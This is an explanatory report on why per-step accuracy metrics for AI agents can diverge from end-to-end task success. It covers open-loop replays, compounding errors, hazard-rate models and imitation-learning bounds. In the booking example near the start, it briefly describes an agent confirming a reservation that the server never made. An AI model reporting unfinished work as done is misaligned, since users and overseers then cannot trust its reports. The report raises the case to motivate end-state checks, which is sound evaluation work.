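# When per-step accuracy metrics hide end-to-end goal failure in AI systems

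## What are step metrics and goal metrics, and how can they disagree?

AI systems often reach a result through a chain of smaller operations. A voice assistant turns sound into words, the words into a request, and the request into a call to another program. A software agent, an AI system that does tasks by clicking, typing or running programs, may take dozens of actions to finish one task. A *step metric* scores individual actions, turns or modules. One example is the share of an agent's clicks that match those of a person who did the same task. A *goal metric* measures whether the system achieved the user's whole aim. The most common is the *task success rate*, the share of whole tasks that a system completes under a stated rule.

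High step scores do not guarantee a high task success rate. Developers sometimes improve the steps and find that the success rate stays the same or falls. How much this matters depends on how the two metrics disagree.

### A table for four at seven

Suppose someone tells a phone assistant, "Book a table for four at seven tonight at Rossi's." A speech recogniser produces a transcript, which developers score by *word error rate* (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the recogniser writes "eleven" for "seven" in this ten-word request, the WER is 10%.

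A second module then fills in the fields that a booking needs, which dialogue researchers call slots: restaurant, date, time and party size. Three of the four match what the user meant. A third module picks the booking tool and sends a well-formed call to the restaurant's server, which accepts it, and the assistant confirms the booking. Every stage after the recogniser processed its input correctly, but the table for four is booked for eleven instead of seven. If the recogniser had dropped the word "a" instead, the WER would still have been 10%, but the booking would have been for the right time.

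The booking can also fail when every earlier step is correct. For example, the transcript, all four slots and the call may be right, but the server times out and the assistant announces a booking anyway. To catch this, a tester needs an *end-state check*, an automatic test of the final result, such as a query to the restaurant's database for a reservation for four at seven tonight in the user's name. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same point with a flight. An agent may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For an agent that writes software, the end-state check is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the new code and check that it does what it should.

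*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of speech systems that take actions, sorts evaluation evidence into six levels. The signal level covers the audio and its transcription, and the semantic level covers whether the system recovered the meaning, such as "four" and "seven" in a request for a reservation. The interaction level covers timing and repair. If the user adds "no, make it eight" after the assistant has sent the request, the assistant may transcribe and understand both sentences perfectly and still leave the reservation at seven. The task level covers whether the system reached the objective in a test environment, the consequence level covers whether the outside world changed as intended, and the human outcome level covers the effect on the person. Most step metrics belong to the first three levels. As Xu and colleagues point out, a benchmark that checks only whether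 the assistant composed a correct tool call gives evidence about the call but not about what follows it, even though it may look like a task evaluation.

A *partial score* falls between step metrics and goal metrics. It gives credit for the share of a task's requirements that a system met, even if the system did not complete the task. The eleven o'clock table scores 75% on this scale and zero on task success. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that must turn what they find into a finished product, uses both kinds of score. A task counts as a success only if every check passes, while looser scores give credit for completed milestones and for the fraction of checks passed. *DecArena* (2026), which tests large groups of cooperating agents, reports the accuracy of intermediate tool outputs as partial credit but rules it out as a substitute for end-to-end success.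 If it were a substitute, a chain of tools with only one correct output could be mistaken for a working one.

### Recorded steps and live runs

Testers usually score an agent's individual actions by comparing them with a recording of a person doing the task. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on agents that operate phones, used this method. At each step, the agent was given the goal and one screenshot from the human demonstration, and asked for the next action. The answer counted as correct if it was the same type of action as the person's and close enough in its details, such as a tap within a set distance of the person's tap. The next screenshot came from the person's recording regardless of the agent's answer.

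This is an *open-loop test*, in which the tester judges each step using a recorded, correct history, so the system's own errors never affect what it sees next. If an agent booking the table taps the wrong date, the next screen still shows the right one. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, note that such a test assumes that the screens are static and that the agent has stayed on the reference path.

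In a *closed-loop test*, the system acts for itself, and each step starts from the results of its earlier ones. The wrong date stays wrong unless the agent notices and goes back to fix it. Sun and colleagues also ran this kind of test, on 309 goals in 37 Android apps. Human operators prepared each phone, watched the agent work, and judged at the end whether it had achieved the goal. Researchers on self-driving cars make the same distinction. Their open-loop scores measure how far a planned path is from a human driver's logged path, while in closed-loop tests the software drives, normally in a simulator. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the open-loop scores "useful for fast iteration but weak as final evidence" in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

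Open-loop and closed-loop describe how a tester runs a test, while step and goal describe what the tester scores. A tester can count good and bad steps in a live run. A tester can also replay a recording and report a "success rate" for whole episodes, as Qu and colleagues do alongside their step scores. The agent never performs the task in such a replay, so that rate is not a goal metric in the sense used here. Some writers also apply "open-loop" to the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for an agent that fixes its whole plan at the start and ignores what happens afterwards. In this report, it always refers to the test.

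### Three kinds of disagreement

The most common disagreement is a *level gap*, as when a system gets 95% of its steps right but completes 60% of its tasks. Arithmetic alone may explain this, since ten independent steps with a 95% success rate all succeed about 60% of the time. The best agent in the *DigiData* tests matched 72.8% of the recorded actions and completed 47.3% of the goals. Such a gap can badly mislead a customer who reads 95% as the chance that a task will succeed. The gap alone does not mislead a developer choosing between two systems, because the same system may still score higher on both metrics.

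In a *ranking reversal*, system A has higher step accuracy but system B completes more tasks, which would mislead a developer who chose between them by step accuracy. Sun and colleagues found a case on a single set of goals. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images and text, matched 49.2% of the recorded actions, while the smallest model they had trained themselves, with one billion parameters, matched 67.6%. In live runs, Qwen2.5-VL completed 39.2% of the goals and the small model 35.0%. That difference is about thirteen goals out of 309, which chance could produce, although the gap was 8.5 points in the same direction when scored by an automated judge. The small model's 18-point lead in step accuracy brought no visible lead in task completion, and that is hard to attribute to chance. Across all the models they compared, step accuracy still had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human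 judgement of task success, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The third kind is a *lost improvement*, where a developer changes a system and its step score rises, but its task success stays flat or falls. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training agents to use graphical interfaces, gives a constructed example. On one screen, two actions lead to success, but the step metric credits only the one that the person in the recording took. In the booking app, the two actions might be typing "Rossi's" into the search box and picking it from a list of favourites. Before training, the agent takes the recorded action 20% of the time, the other good action 70% of the time and one that makes the task fail 10% of the time, so its step score is 0.2 and its chance of success is 0.9. After training on the recordings, it takes the recorded action 40% of the time, the other good action 10%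 of the time and the failing one 50% of the time. Its step score doubles to 0.4, but its chance of success drops to 0.5.

The example shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The weakness it relies on does occur in practice, though. Anthropic advises developers not to check that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

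Reversals and lost improvements are worth separating because a step metric can be reliable about one and not the other. Step scores might rank twenty unrelated systems quite well, if strong systems tend to be strong at everything, but still be wrong about whether a small change to any one of them helps or hurts.

### Why developers score steps anyway

Researchers use step metrics largely because they take less time and money. The live *DigiData* test needed a person to set up, supervise and judge each attempt, while the open-loop version needs only stored screenshots and a few lines of code. The open-loop version also gives every system the same input, whereas live apps change from week to week and users phrase the same request differently. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, recommends that funders prefer tests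 based on real use. It acknowledges that these take far more time and money, especially for interactive behaviour, which a fixed data set cannot really capture.

Step metrics also provide more data. The demonstrations in *DigiData* average 9.2 steps, so 300 such tasks yield about 2,800 step judgements but only 300 goal judgements. The gain in precision is smaller than the difference in counts, because errors within a task tend to occur together. When tasks are very hard, the goal metric may not distinguish between systems or show that one has improved. On *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer work that people complete 82.62% of the time, five of the eight agents completed no tasks, two more stayed below 3%, and the best reached 11.53%.

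A goal metric doesn't show where a system failed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared small web agents whose task success rates were all between 34% and 37%. Scores taken during the tasks showed that the agents had different weaknesses. UI-TARS explored websites well but was weak at carrying out the final action, while Fara took few steps and saw too little of the site. These agents need different repairs, which their success rates alone would not have revealed. A practitioners' guide, *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, recommends scoring end-to-end success first. To show developers where to look, it then recommends counting failed runs by the last stage that worked and the first that did not. In its example, twelve failures fall between writing a database query and running it, and two fall between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

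### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Language processing researchers drew a similar distinction decades before there were agents. Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers set it out in a mid-1990s book on evaluation. A workshop summary, *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, quotes the book's definition, in which *intrinsic* criteria relate to a system's own objective and *extrinsic* criteria relate to its function, meaning its role in some larger purpose. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a search engine that contains a module for extracting facts from sentences. An intrinsic test compares the extracted facts with an answer key. An extrinsic test swaps the module for another and measures whether the search results improve.

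Step metrics are mostly intrinsic and goal metrics mostly extrinsic, but the match is inexact because whether a metric is intrinsic depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is a translation program alone, the quality of the translation is intrinsic and the ease with which human editors can correct it is extrinsic. If the system includes the editors, the speed at which they and the program produce finished text is intrinsic. Resnik and Lin therefore also distinguish component evaluation from end-to-end evaluation. A component test of a parser (a program that works out sentence structure) uses word labels that a human has corrected, while an end-to-end test uses the labels that an actual labelling program produced, including any errors. Like the recorded screenshots in an open-loop test, the corrected labels prevent mistakes in earlier steps from affecting the step being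 tested.

*Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (Sparck Jones, 1994) describes a trade-off in which component tests explain more than end-to-end tests but are also more problematic. *Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001) criticises speech recognition research for resting on a hidden assumption that better performance on the subtask brings better performance on the task. Its counterexample is a pair of travel-enquiry dialogues. In one, the recogniser gets every word right. In the other, it garbles the user's opening request and the system asks a follow-up question, but after the same number of turns both sides have the same information as in the first.

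Step metrics and goal metrics can disagree in two directions, and Resnik and Lin expect both. In some pipelines errors multiply, so good components produce a poor overall result. In others the components compensate for one another's errors. For example, search engines that translate a query word by word into another language translate badly, yet they find documents about as well as engines working in one language, because documents contain several words for the same idea.

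In *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, Sparck Jones and Galliers concluded that nobody can meaningfully evaluate a general-purpose language system until it has a specific task. Walter (1998) disagreed in her review of the book. She thought their own method of listing every factor that affects performance could describe a general system's limits, and so the classes of task it would suit. The disagreement matters to anyone who sells a component. The maker of a speech recogniser, for example, cannot know whether customers will use it to book tables or to dictate letters, and has little except step metrics to judge it by.

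## How does step accuracy turn into task success over many steps?

The 60% figure for ten independent steps at 95% accuracy is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times. In general, suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and a task needs t steps, all of them correct. The chance that the first two are correct is p × p, the chance for the first three is p × p × p, and so on:

success = p^t

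A developer may want to know instead how long a task can be before the success rate drops to some level s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The *horizon length* H is the number of steps a system can complete before its chance of an error-free run falls below s, usually 50%.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Horizon at 50% |
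|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Small step errors ruin long tasks. Many people would call a benchmark solved at 99%, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, remark, yet a system with that accuracy makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. (Half of its runs have failed by step 69. A few long runs pull the average up.)

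*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises a more hopeful consequence of the same formula. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the horizon, while raising it from 98% to 99% extends the horizon from 34 steps to 69. The next two doublings need gains of only a half and then a quarter of a percentage point, to 99.5% and 99.75%, so progress would seem to be slowing on a chart of step accuracy even as the horizon kept doubling.

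All this assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is the same at every step, and that the system never repairs a mistake, but none of these assumptions holds in real systems.

### When errors cluster

The same step accuracy can produce different task success rates, depending on how the errors are spread across tasks. Suppose a system with 95% step accuracy attempts 100 tasks of ten steps each, and a single error makes a task fail. The system makes 50 errors in these 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, some tasks contain two or three of them, and about 60 tasks contain none and succeed. If every failed task contains exactly one error, 50 tasks succeed. If all the errors fall in the same five tasks, the other 95 succeed.

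A less accurate system can therefore complete more tasks. Over 100 ten-step tasks, a system with 94% step accuracy makes 60 errors. If these average two per failed task, 30 tasks fail and 70 succeed, whereas a 95% system with independent errors completes about 60. Even this mild clustering of errors can reverse the ranking. The longer the task, the harder it is to infer task success from step accuracy alone. For 100-step tasks at 99% step accuracy, the success rate could be anywhere from zero to 99%.

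Errors cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a system is perfect on half of its ten-step tasks and 90% accurate per step on the rest. Its overall step accuracy is again 95%, but it completes 67% of the tasks, compared with 60% if all the tasks were equally hard.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that outcomes clustered strongly in Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use office and programming tools. Twenty-two models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. All three attempts failed in 65.0% of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%. About 24% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, about 54% of the pairs would have had mixed results.

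Errors may also cluster within a run. Lee counted a tool call as off the usual path if fewer than half of the successful runs on that task used the tool. After one such call, the chance that the next was also off the path rose by 22.7 percentage points. Lee argues that this drift contributes to failure because successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task differ in how much they drift. But the difference became detectable only about three-quarters of the way through the runs, and an agent that has already made mistakes may well try unusual tools, so some of the drift could be a result of earlier problems.

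### When errors breed errors

If the error rate varies along the way, p^t becomes a product of different numbers. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat p^t as a baseline only and give the general form:

success over N steps = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

Here λ₁ is the chance of failing at step 1, λ₂ is the chance of failing at step 2 for runs that survived step 1, and so on. Statisticians call λ the *hazard*. It can rise or fall as the task proceeds, and the average step score doesn't show which.

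To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave a language model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. Because the model was given all the knowledge it needed in the dictionary and the plan in the words, any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

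The study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A system with a constant per-step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall that far. Reaching 50% at 15 turns corresponds to a constant per-step accuracy of about 95.5%, which is lower than the model's first-step accuracy would suggest.

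Testing the components separately would not have revealed the problem either. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when asked only for lookups or only for sums of two numbers. When they were given the numbers and asked only for the running total, their accuracy declined slowly. The full task, which combines lookup with a running total, was harder than any of these.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even a wrong one, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns do not explain the drop. They considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

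Both explanations were right. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone lowered it. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations of a text, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a string of wrong answers. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. An open-loop test always supplies a clean history, so it measures such models at their most accurate.

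By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Another is that the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

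Simpler remedies helped less. Self-conditioning persisted in Gemma3 models told to reason step by step. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled its context window, but made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models. Showing the model only the most recent turns did help, but in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent booking a trip with the same restriction would lose the budget that the user mentioned at the start.

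The result on thinking is encouraging because the leading models now reason this way, but it comes from one model family doing addition. Thinking also greatly increased how much work a model could do in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 dictionary entries in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, while large models answering without written reasoning could not manage more than six.

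Whether self-conditioning explains failures in ordinary agent work is harder to establish. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent might also do that because it is stuck on something too hard for it.

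Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, on a 400-step bookkeeping task that included numbering each record. Without intervention, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the model's history to be ten too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Each new number was still one more than the last, so a metric that checks only the increment would have scored these steps as correct even though the numbers were wrong. Adding a reminder of the correct count before each message fixed the numbering within two steps.

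The model also had to flag records it had seen before, and its error rate on this task rose about sixfold after step 200. The later steps were harder, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the model got worse over the run. Records repeated after a gap of 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the run, and for gaps of 5 or 40 steps the model missed no more repeats late than early. It did raise more false alarms late in the run, but by then there were also more old records to confuse with new ones. Serval points out that a curve of surviving runs declines whether the error rate is constant or rising, so testers have to measure errors at each step to tell which is happening.

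### When agents repair their errors

The formula p^t treats any error as failing the whole task. This is too pessimistic, because agents can often recover from an error, for example by going back after opening the wrong page. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

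Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. If every error were fatal, all three figures would be zero. The 20.6% suggests that some errors have little effect on the result even when they aren't fixed. The gap between 20.6% and 60.0% probably overstates the benefit of recovery, because errors are easier to fix in easy tasks, which are also easier to finish. Fixing only some of the errors seems to help little.

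Other measurements are less favourable. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks, and it corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained errors. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents can continue from a point where something has already gone wrong. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of attempts, or 27% when it received a repair plan. The *SecondChance* rates are not directly comparable with Duan's because complete recovery requires more than correcting the original error. Task success did not reliably indicate recovery in this benchmark. In one simulated app environment, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own check left the original error uncorrected.

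Wang and colleagues use a small model with invented numbers to show how much recovery could matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently but may also recover. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are still clean after 100 steps, which matches p^t for 97% accuracy. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 60% are clean. Both systems make errors at the same rate on clean runs and differ only in whether they can recover. A step metric that compares actions with a recording may even penalise recovery, because going back to fix a mistake takes actions that the recording doesn't contain.

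To recover, an agent first has to notice the error. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, the figures don't measure how often agents catch errors in general. Training agents to notice errors is also difficult. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to correct them (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*). Performance barely improved, and models that spotted their own error often repeated it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, including its mistakes, has worked better.

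Developers can also build error correction around the model. Meyerson and colleagues used this approach to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a single error. They asked for one move at a time, gave each model call only the information needed for that move, and discarded answers that were suspiciously long or badly formatted. They then repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer and the votes are independent, the chance that the right answer wins is

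1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99% and a required lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the chance of finishing the puzzle is roughly one in three. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. But voting cannot fix a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Meyerson and colleagues also knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into moves. Majority voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running-sum task.

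### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps that anyone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time, specifically the number of minutes a skilled person would need for the task. He used data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate drops to 50%. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each of those minutes. This is p^t again, with minutes in place of steps, and success declines like a radioactive material with a half-life:

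success = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning it completes half of one-hour tasks, would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 19 minutes, 90% of those lasting about 9 minutes, and 99% of those lasting about 52 seconds. Ord thought that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, any of which could cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

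The model fitted the data only roughly. Under the model, the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a ratio of four to six. Human success rates also fell more slowly with task length than a half-life predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

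In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its parameter k determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), falls over time (k below 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon completes about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under constant hazard, but its 99% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to about 3. The log-logistic curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concluded that nobody yet knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

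Even the declining hazard may be an illusion caused by mixing easy and hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Its hazard is constant on every task, but appears to drop sharply after the first hour in these combined totals because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by then.

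Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, however much data they include. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because if tasks of the same length are either easy or nearly impossible for an agent, two attempts at one task will usually end the same way. The rate at which both succeed therefore indicates how much of the curve's shape comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that hazards fall within a task. For the five most capable models in METR's earlier data release, hazards appeared to rise, as they would if errors compounded.

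That finding is tentative. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the later release that people had timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also treats a one-hour task as equivalent to the first hour of a longer one, an assumption that cannot be tested with METR's data. Longer tasks may be harder minute for minute. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on progressively longer portions of the same task to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open question. Without such a theory, a developer who needs to know how often an agent will complete 200-step tasks has to test it on tasks of that length.

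## Why can a system score well on recorded steps and fail when it acts for itself?

Running agents on 200-step tasks is slow and expensive, so developers often test them on recordings instead. In such an open-loop test, the agent sees the goal, one recorded screen at a time and usually a list of the actions so far, and must give the next action. In *GUI-Libra*, a step counts as correct only if the action type, the screen location and any typed text all match the recording.

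Scoring an agent against a person's recorded steps differs from real use in two ways. The agent never faces a screen that its own mistake produced, which tends to make the score too high. It also loses credit for sensible actions that differ from the person's, which tends to make the score too low. An agent with a step score of 80% could therefore do much worse or much better in live use than that score suggests.

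### Mistakes without consequences

An agent that taps the wrong date in a booking app loses credit for only one step in a replay, but in a live run every later action may go towards the wrong booking. If the agent learned from people who rarely made mistakes, it may never have seen the screens that follow one. The error-free history in a replay also prevents self-conditioning, the tendency of some models to make more errors after seeing their own.

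*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train a system to copy an expert's demonstrations. The system learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. If its error rate is ε in the situations that the expert meets, and the task has H steps, the number of bad steps it takes when it acts for itself can grow in proportion to εH².

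*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the squared term. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the system never recovers, it loses that step and all the remaining ones, H − t + 1 in total. Weighting each loss by its probability and summing over t gives roughly εH²/2 when errors are rare.

With a 1% error rate, such a system has an open-loop score of 99% at every task length. When it acts for itself, it wastes an average of 0.53 steps on a ten-step task and 1.97 on a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. On a 100-step task it wastes about 37 steps. The growth slows there because a system cannot waste more steps than the task has. If each error spoiled only its own step, as in a replay, the average losses would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

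These figures count wasted steps, not failed tasks. The chance of an error-free run is still p^t, as in the previous section. The square matters most when damage accumulates, as when a car drifts further from its lane or an agent keeps editing the wrong file.

Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better general guarantee is possible for behaviour cloning, as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) explains. But this is a worst case, in which the system never recovers. The web and desktop agents studied by Duan and colleagues corrected about half of their own errors, so they would lose much less.

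### Good actions that score zero

A recording contains one route through a task, although apps usually offer several. *GUI-Libra* calls scores based on such recordings *partially verifiable*, because an action that matches the recording is valid, but one that doesn't match may also be valid.

Even a match with the recorded step is good evidence only if the recording is right. The same paper found errors in the action types or screen positions of about 20% of steps in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings, so an agent could be marked wrong for tapping the correct button. The paper's cleaned version keeps 398 of 500 sampled steps.

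In the paper's one-screen example from the first section, the matching score doubles, but the true chance of success falls because the agent takes the other good action much less often. A developer who sees only the matching score cannot distinguish this from training that removed mistakes.

### What a matching score guarantees

A theorem in *GUI-Libra* combines the two problems:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

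- J is the chance that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the matching score, the average chance that the agent takes the recorded action on a recorded screen.
- η (eta) is the average chance that it takes a different but valid action on those screens. What remains, 1 − M − η, is its rate of invalid actions there.
- C measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. For each screen and each step number, take the chance that the agent is on that screen at that step, and divide it by the screen's share of all recorded screens. C is the largest of these ratios.

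The theorem assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings. The theorem holds because the chance that a run contains an invalid action is at most the sum of the chances at each step, and straying can multiply each of those chances by at most C.

In the one-screen example, H and C are both 1, and the bound is exact. Before training, M is 0.2 and η is 0.7, so the bound is 1 − (1 − 0.2 − 0.7) = 0.9. After training, M is 0.4 and η is 0.1, so the bound is 1 − (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 0.5. But the developer could not calculate this from an ordinary open-loop test, which measures M but not η.

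The bound soon becomes uninformative as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent acts validly on 99% of the recorded screens from ten-step tasks in which every screen is different. The agent is always on the opening screen at step one, but opening screens make up only a tenth of the recorded screens, so C is at least 10 even if the agent never strays. The bound is therefore at most 1 − 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 0. If errors were independent and the agent never recovered from them, it would still complete about 90% of the tasks.

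The bound is even weaker when the agent strays to screens that are rare in the recordings. If a "date unavailable" screen makes up one in a thousand recorded screens, but the agent has a 10% chance of being on it at step six, C is at least 100. If a mistake leads to a screen that nobody recorded, the theorem does not apply.

The inequality is therefore useless for forecasting a success rate, but it helps compare agents. If two agents stray about equally and use unrecorded valid actions about equally often, the one with the higher matching score has the better guarantee. Otherwise, the matching score could rank them in the wrong order.

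### Keeping an agent close to the recordings

To test this idea, *GUI-Libra* trained agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for matching recorded actions. Some runs added a penalty for moving far from the model's behaviour at the start of this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In theory, it limits both straying and changes in η. *GUI-Libra* saved versions of two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, at intervals during training and scored each version on recorded AndroidControl steps and on live tasks in AndroidWorld, which checks whether the phone ends up in the correct state.

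| Training | Linear correlation, recorded and live scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The difference fits the theory, but successive versions of one model resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate agents would.

In the runs without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while live performance got worse. The open-loop score on held-out AndroidControl steps also got worse, which was a warning sign that a developer watching only the reward would have missed.

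### Computer agents that kept their ranking

Testers can also reduce the problem of alternative routes by recording more of them. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentNetBench, an open-loop test of 100 Windows and macOS tasks in which annotators listed several acceptable actions for each step. A click counts as correct if it lands anywhere inside the target area. The agent must also declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

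The paper compares these scores with success on OSWorld-Verified, a live benchmark of desktop tasks with automatic end-state checks. It reports a clear positive relationship when agents have at most 15 steps, in the form of a power law, meaning that task success varies with step accuracy raised to some power. These five agents have scores on both tests:

| Agent | Recorded steps correct | Live tasks completed within 15 steps |
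|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

Only OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B swap places, and the 1.7-point difference between their live scores is small enough to be due to chance. Training may also explain the swap, since the OpenCUA models had learned from other tasks in the collection that supplied the recordings. The average step score may also give too little weight to stopping, a decision that comes up only once per task. OpenAI CUA ended 80.0% of the recorded tasks at the right step, while OpenCUA-7B ended only 44.3% at the right step.

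The ranking held even though the live tasks were different and ran on Ubuntu, a third operating system. The sizes of the gaps changed, however. The gap between the larger Qwen model and OpenAI CUA is 6.1 points on the recordings and 21.6 points live.

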